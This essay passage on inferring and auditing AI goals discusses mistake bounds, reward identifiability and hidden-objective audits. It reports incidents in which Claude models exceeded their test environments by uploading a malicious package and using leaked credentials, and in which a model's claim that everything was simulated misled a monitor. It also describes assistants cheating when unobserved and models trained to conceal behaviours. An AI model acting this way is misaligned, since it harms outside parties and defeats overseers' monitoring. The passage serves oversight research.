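| Beliefs about being observed | Which of eight signs, such as a mention of logging, it takes to mean that someone is watching | 256 | 8 |
| Competence | Which of 20 ways to cheat it can carry out | 1,048,576 | 20 |

Each combination determines whether the assistant cheats on each task. The assistant cheats if it can carry out a method that would work, if cheating would increase the kind of reward it seeks within its planning horizon, and if it sees no sign that someone is watching.

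Multiplying the options gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, versions of "seeks reward". If each of six categories needs this much detail, there are about 26 billion hypotheses and the bound is 34 mistakes. Overseers can't take a vote among six bare labels, because the labels make no predictions, so the apparent bound of two mistakes doesn't apply.

Most of the increase comes from competence. Overseers could ask the assistant to try each of the 20 methods in a harmless test, which would lower the bound to 14 mistakes, as long as the assistant doesn't hide what it can do.

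The bound is low only because the question is narrow. To predict every word the assistant writes, the overseers would also need to know which facts it has learned, and describing those facts could take billions of bits.

### Goals with many parts

An agent may also care about several things to different degrees. The bound by Amin and colleagues on how often an AI surprises a person covers preferences of this kind. For d preferences, each a number between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of ε, the AI makes at most

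2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes. For ε = 0.1, that is 101 mistakes for three numbers, 1,064 for ten and about 121,000 for a hundred. By comparison, picking one goal from a list of a hundred takes at most six mistakes. A better learner might improve on the formula, but Amin and colleagues also proved that some sequences of tasks force a number of mistakes proportional to d × log(1/ε). The cost therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the number of parts.

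Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, found similar growth in the amount of communication that agreement requires. In this model, N people and AI systems exchange messages until their estimates for each of M objectives differ by at most ε, with high probability. In the worst case, they have to exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

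Doubling the number of objectives doubles this lower limit, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it. Participants can exchange these bits without anyone doing harm, so the bits are not mistakes. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small set of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode all human values.

### A shorter list is more likely to omit the truth

Overseers can shorten a list by settling some details in advance. Suppose they settle 20 yes/no details and are 90 per cent sure of each. This lowers the mistake bound by 20, but if their errors are independent, the chance that they are right about all 20 is 12 per cent. In the other 88 per cent of cases, the target is missing from the list, so the theorem does not guarantee the bound.

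If mistakes do little harm, it is better to leave doubtful yes/no details open, since each one adds at most one mistake. If mistakes are unacceptable, each open detail can double the number of queries, so the overseers have a strong reason to settle it, even at the risk of getting it wrong.

Leaving details open doesn't help with a detail that nobody has thought of. Suppose the coding assistant also cheats whenever a task would take it more than an hour. None of the 26 billion hypotheses includes task length. If the early tasks are all short, one of the hypotheses may predict the assistant's behavior perfectly for months, and the overseers may conclude that they have found the truth. They will then be surprised when the assistant cheats on long tasks.

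If the long tasks eventually refute every hypothesis, the overseers will know that the target isn't on the list, because the target would never be refuted. They can also avoid running out of hypotheses by using the weighted vote that tolerates errors. If the best hypothesis is wrong about one task in a thousand, the bound is about 2,500 mistakes in a million tasks, as long as nobody chooses tasks to exploit the missing detail.

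### The break-ins of 2026

Recorded failures show whether the lists contain the right details. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

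In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This counts against scheming and fits a model whose goal is to complete its task, which could come under "reward" or "proxies" on Kokotajlo's list. So the right category was probably on the lists. But overseers could not have predicted from either label what the model would do when it found evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic's own checks before release also gave no warning of behaviour this severe.

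In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later tested this explanation by editing the Mythos 5 transcript at a point shortly before the harmful actions and letting the model continue from there many times. The table compares the results with two simple hypotheses.

| | Hints that the internet is real | An explicit statement that it is real |
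|---|---|---|
| Prediction if it attacks only when sure the target is simulated | It stops more often | It stops |
| Prediction if it doesn't care about real harm | No change | No change |
| What Mythos 5 did | No clear change | It stopped uploading by the original route |

When the model was about to commit to the upload, it said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs with the hints, up from about 11 per cent without them. It still took actions outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of runs. After an explicit statement, the model never pursued the original upload, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

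Neither simple hypothesis fits. A better one is that Mythos 5 continues unless the evidence is unmistakable, but this doesn't establish why. The model may have sincerely thought it was more likely to be in a simulation, or it may have used that idea as an excuse to continue. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased, but found only weak evidence that it had doubts it didn't express.

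Other models followed different rules. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but usually said it had permission to attack. It approached the target in 69 per cent of runs, and in 67 per cent when given more evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and a stronger note from the operator reduced it to zero. An unreleased research model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of runs after it recognised a real company's name, but it stopped in every run when its reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real. A single entry for "wants to complete its task" would have to cover all three models, even though they respond differently to the same kind of evidence.

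The theorem requires every mistake to be noticed, and the incidents also show how hard that is. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January 2026, which it found only in August. Anthropic also ran one of its monitors, an AI system that looks for dangerous behaviour, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 per cent when researchers removed the reasoning. The model's claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too.

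### Different goals can produce the same behaviour

Anthropic later tested newer models in a simulated version of the PyPI incident. Claude Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33 per cent of runs, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 did so only when its output described the environment as fake. Because the environment was fake, the test can't show whether the model would avoid harming real systems or would call them fake too and harm them anyway.

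Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable if we don't know how an agent makes decisions. They split an agent into a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour from that goal, because a planner can ignore the goal and always produce the same behaviour.

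For example, we could explain an AI that completes its tasks by saying that it wants to complete them and plans well. But at least three other explanations fit every action just as well:

- It has no preferences, and its planner follows a fixed rule.
- It gets satisfaction from exactly the action it takes in each situation, and its planner seeks immediate satisfaction.
- It dislikes exactly those actions, and its planner always chooses what it dislikes most.

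Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. A goal and planner together determine the behaviour, so they can't take many fewer bits to describe than the behaviour does. The three odd explanations take only a few more bits to describe than the behaviour, so they are close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few bits, so the opposite of a sensible goal has a similar description length. These arguments assume a reasonable description language, since someone could design one that gives the sensible explanation the shortest description.

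Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human preferences, but their argument applies to any agent. They propose adding assumptions about the goal or the planner that observation can't supply, but those assumptions can be wrong too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far an agent can depart from several standard models of decision-making before those models lead to false conclusions about its goal.

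This ambiguity doesn't raise the mistake bound, because explanations that always predict the same actions count as one hypothesis. Overseers can therefore predict an AI perfectly without ever learning what it wants. This matters when they use the inferred goal for something else, such as predicting a successor with the same goal and a better planner.

### When does the remaining ambiguity matter?

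*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether ambiguity is harmful. It represents a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent can take, and groups together all the reward functions that the available data can't distinguish. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular purpose if every reward function in the group leads to the same result.

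One harmless change is to give each situation s a value Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole course of action, the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting point, which the agent can't change, so the best course of action stays the same.

Other ambiguities are harmless only while the environment stays the same. If a step is impossible, its reward can take any value without affecting behaviour. For example, testing an AI in a sealed environment gives overseers no direct evidence of how it values actions that need internet access. If someone then accidentally connects it to the internet, goals that the overseers couldn't tell apart may lead to very different actions.

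Some goals differ only in rare decisions. Suppose two goals lead to different actions in one decision in a million, at random. After a million decisions, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the difference hasn't appeared, so no mistake has revealed it.

### Choosing tests that separate the goals

Overseers who can choose the tests don't have to wait for differences to appear. In the problem Amin and colleagues study, an AI that always faces the same task copies the person's demonstration and may never learn the rest of their preferences. An AI that can design the tasks learns much faster.

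In their method, each task offers a choice in every situation between staying there and moving to a fixed reference point. The AI sets an extra reward for staying. The person's choice shows whether their preference for staying is above or below a certain level, which lets the AI halve the range of possible values. It does this for every situation at once, so seven tasks are enough to find all the values to within 0.01. But the method assumes that the person always makes the best choice and that the AI can build any task it likes.

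Checking for one particular goal can take fewer questions than discovering an unknown one. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that makes the best choices for its goal, which is a weighted sum of features that the tester knows. If the robot reveals the weights, one question is enough. The tester can also ask it to compare courses of action. If the tester can build the test environments, observing the robot's full policy in two of them can verify its goal for an infinite family of environments.

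But Brown and colleagues point out that exact verification is impossible if the tester can only ask which action the robot would take. For example, a robot indifferent between all outcomes could behave perfectly by chance. Asking the robot directly about its goal avoids this problem only if it answers truthfully, and a schemer would have a reason to lie.

Editing transcripts, as Anthropic did, is a practical way to choose tests without relying on the AI's account of its own goals. Researchers added evidence to which the model should respond differently depending on which explanation of its behavior was correct, then watched what it did. They could do this only after learning from the incidents which explanations to compare.

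### How well do audits find hidden goals?

An audit's success depends heavily on what the auditors know in advance. In *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), Bou, Patel and colleagues compared a language model's replies before and after training with a known reward, and tried to infer the reward from the differences. They decided before they started that every candidate would be a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) had already inferred rewards from language models' behaviour and found that several could fit it.

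Bou and colleagues kept a range of plausible weights, which narrowed over five rounds of evidence. When they tried to recover a reward for helpfulness, the recovered reward scored the trained model's reply higher in about 73 per cent of pairs. In some of the other pairs, the trained model's reply may have been no better. The narrowing of the range doesn't show that the right reward was in the class, because the method will settle on the best available candidate even if all of them are wrong. In a test on toxic language, five rounds produced a much narrower range than one round, but accuracy was similar.

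The reward inferred in later rounds was still useful. Training the original model on it reduced toxic replies about as much as training on the true reward did. Training on the reward from the first round instead led the model to write broken, evasive text that earned a high score. So an inferred goal can be good enough for one purpose without being exactly right, as Skalse and colleagues' test allows.

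Auditors without a fixed hypothesis class have to think of the right hypothesis themselves. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which four teams investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit errors in its reward. The teams didn't know the model's hidden objective, and three of the four found it.

In a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a model with 70 billion parameters. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained each version not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version and wrote ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

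| Audit | What the auditors had in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bou and colleagues, helpfulness | A fixed class of reward functions | Agreed with about 73% of pairs |
| Hidden-objective game, 2025 | No knowledge of the objective | 3 of 4 teams succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat | No knowledge of the behaviour | 35.5% of audits succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | No knowledge of the behaviour | 58.0% of audits succeeded |

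If the agent had been given a list of the 14 behaviours, ten different random guesses from it would have included the right one 71 per cent of the time, which is better than the agent did with any tool overall. With a complete prediction for each behaviour, the halving algorithm would make at most three mistakes in finding the right one. The agent's main difficulty was therefore thinking of the right behaviour, not choosing it from a short list.

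The agent often failed to find the right hypothesis even when it had relevant evidence. For example, one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries of the model's conversations that described this directly, but mistook it for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy compared with coming up with the right one.

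The success rate also depended on how the researchers trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it ranged from 51 per cent for the easiest group of models to 22 per cent for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so stronger auditors may do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training.

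An incomplete set of suggestions can help auditors find some behaviours but make them miss others. One of their tools gave the agent summaries of conversations from an automated auditing system called Petri, which mostly tested high-stakes situations such as opportunities for sabotage. With these summaries, the agent recognised models that defer to users even when the users are wrong in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17. But it recognised models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60. It questioned the models roughly a third as often as it did without the summaries, and in half of the audits that used them, its questions were about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were not among the 14 behaviours.
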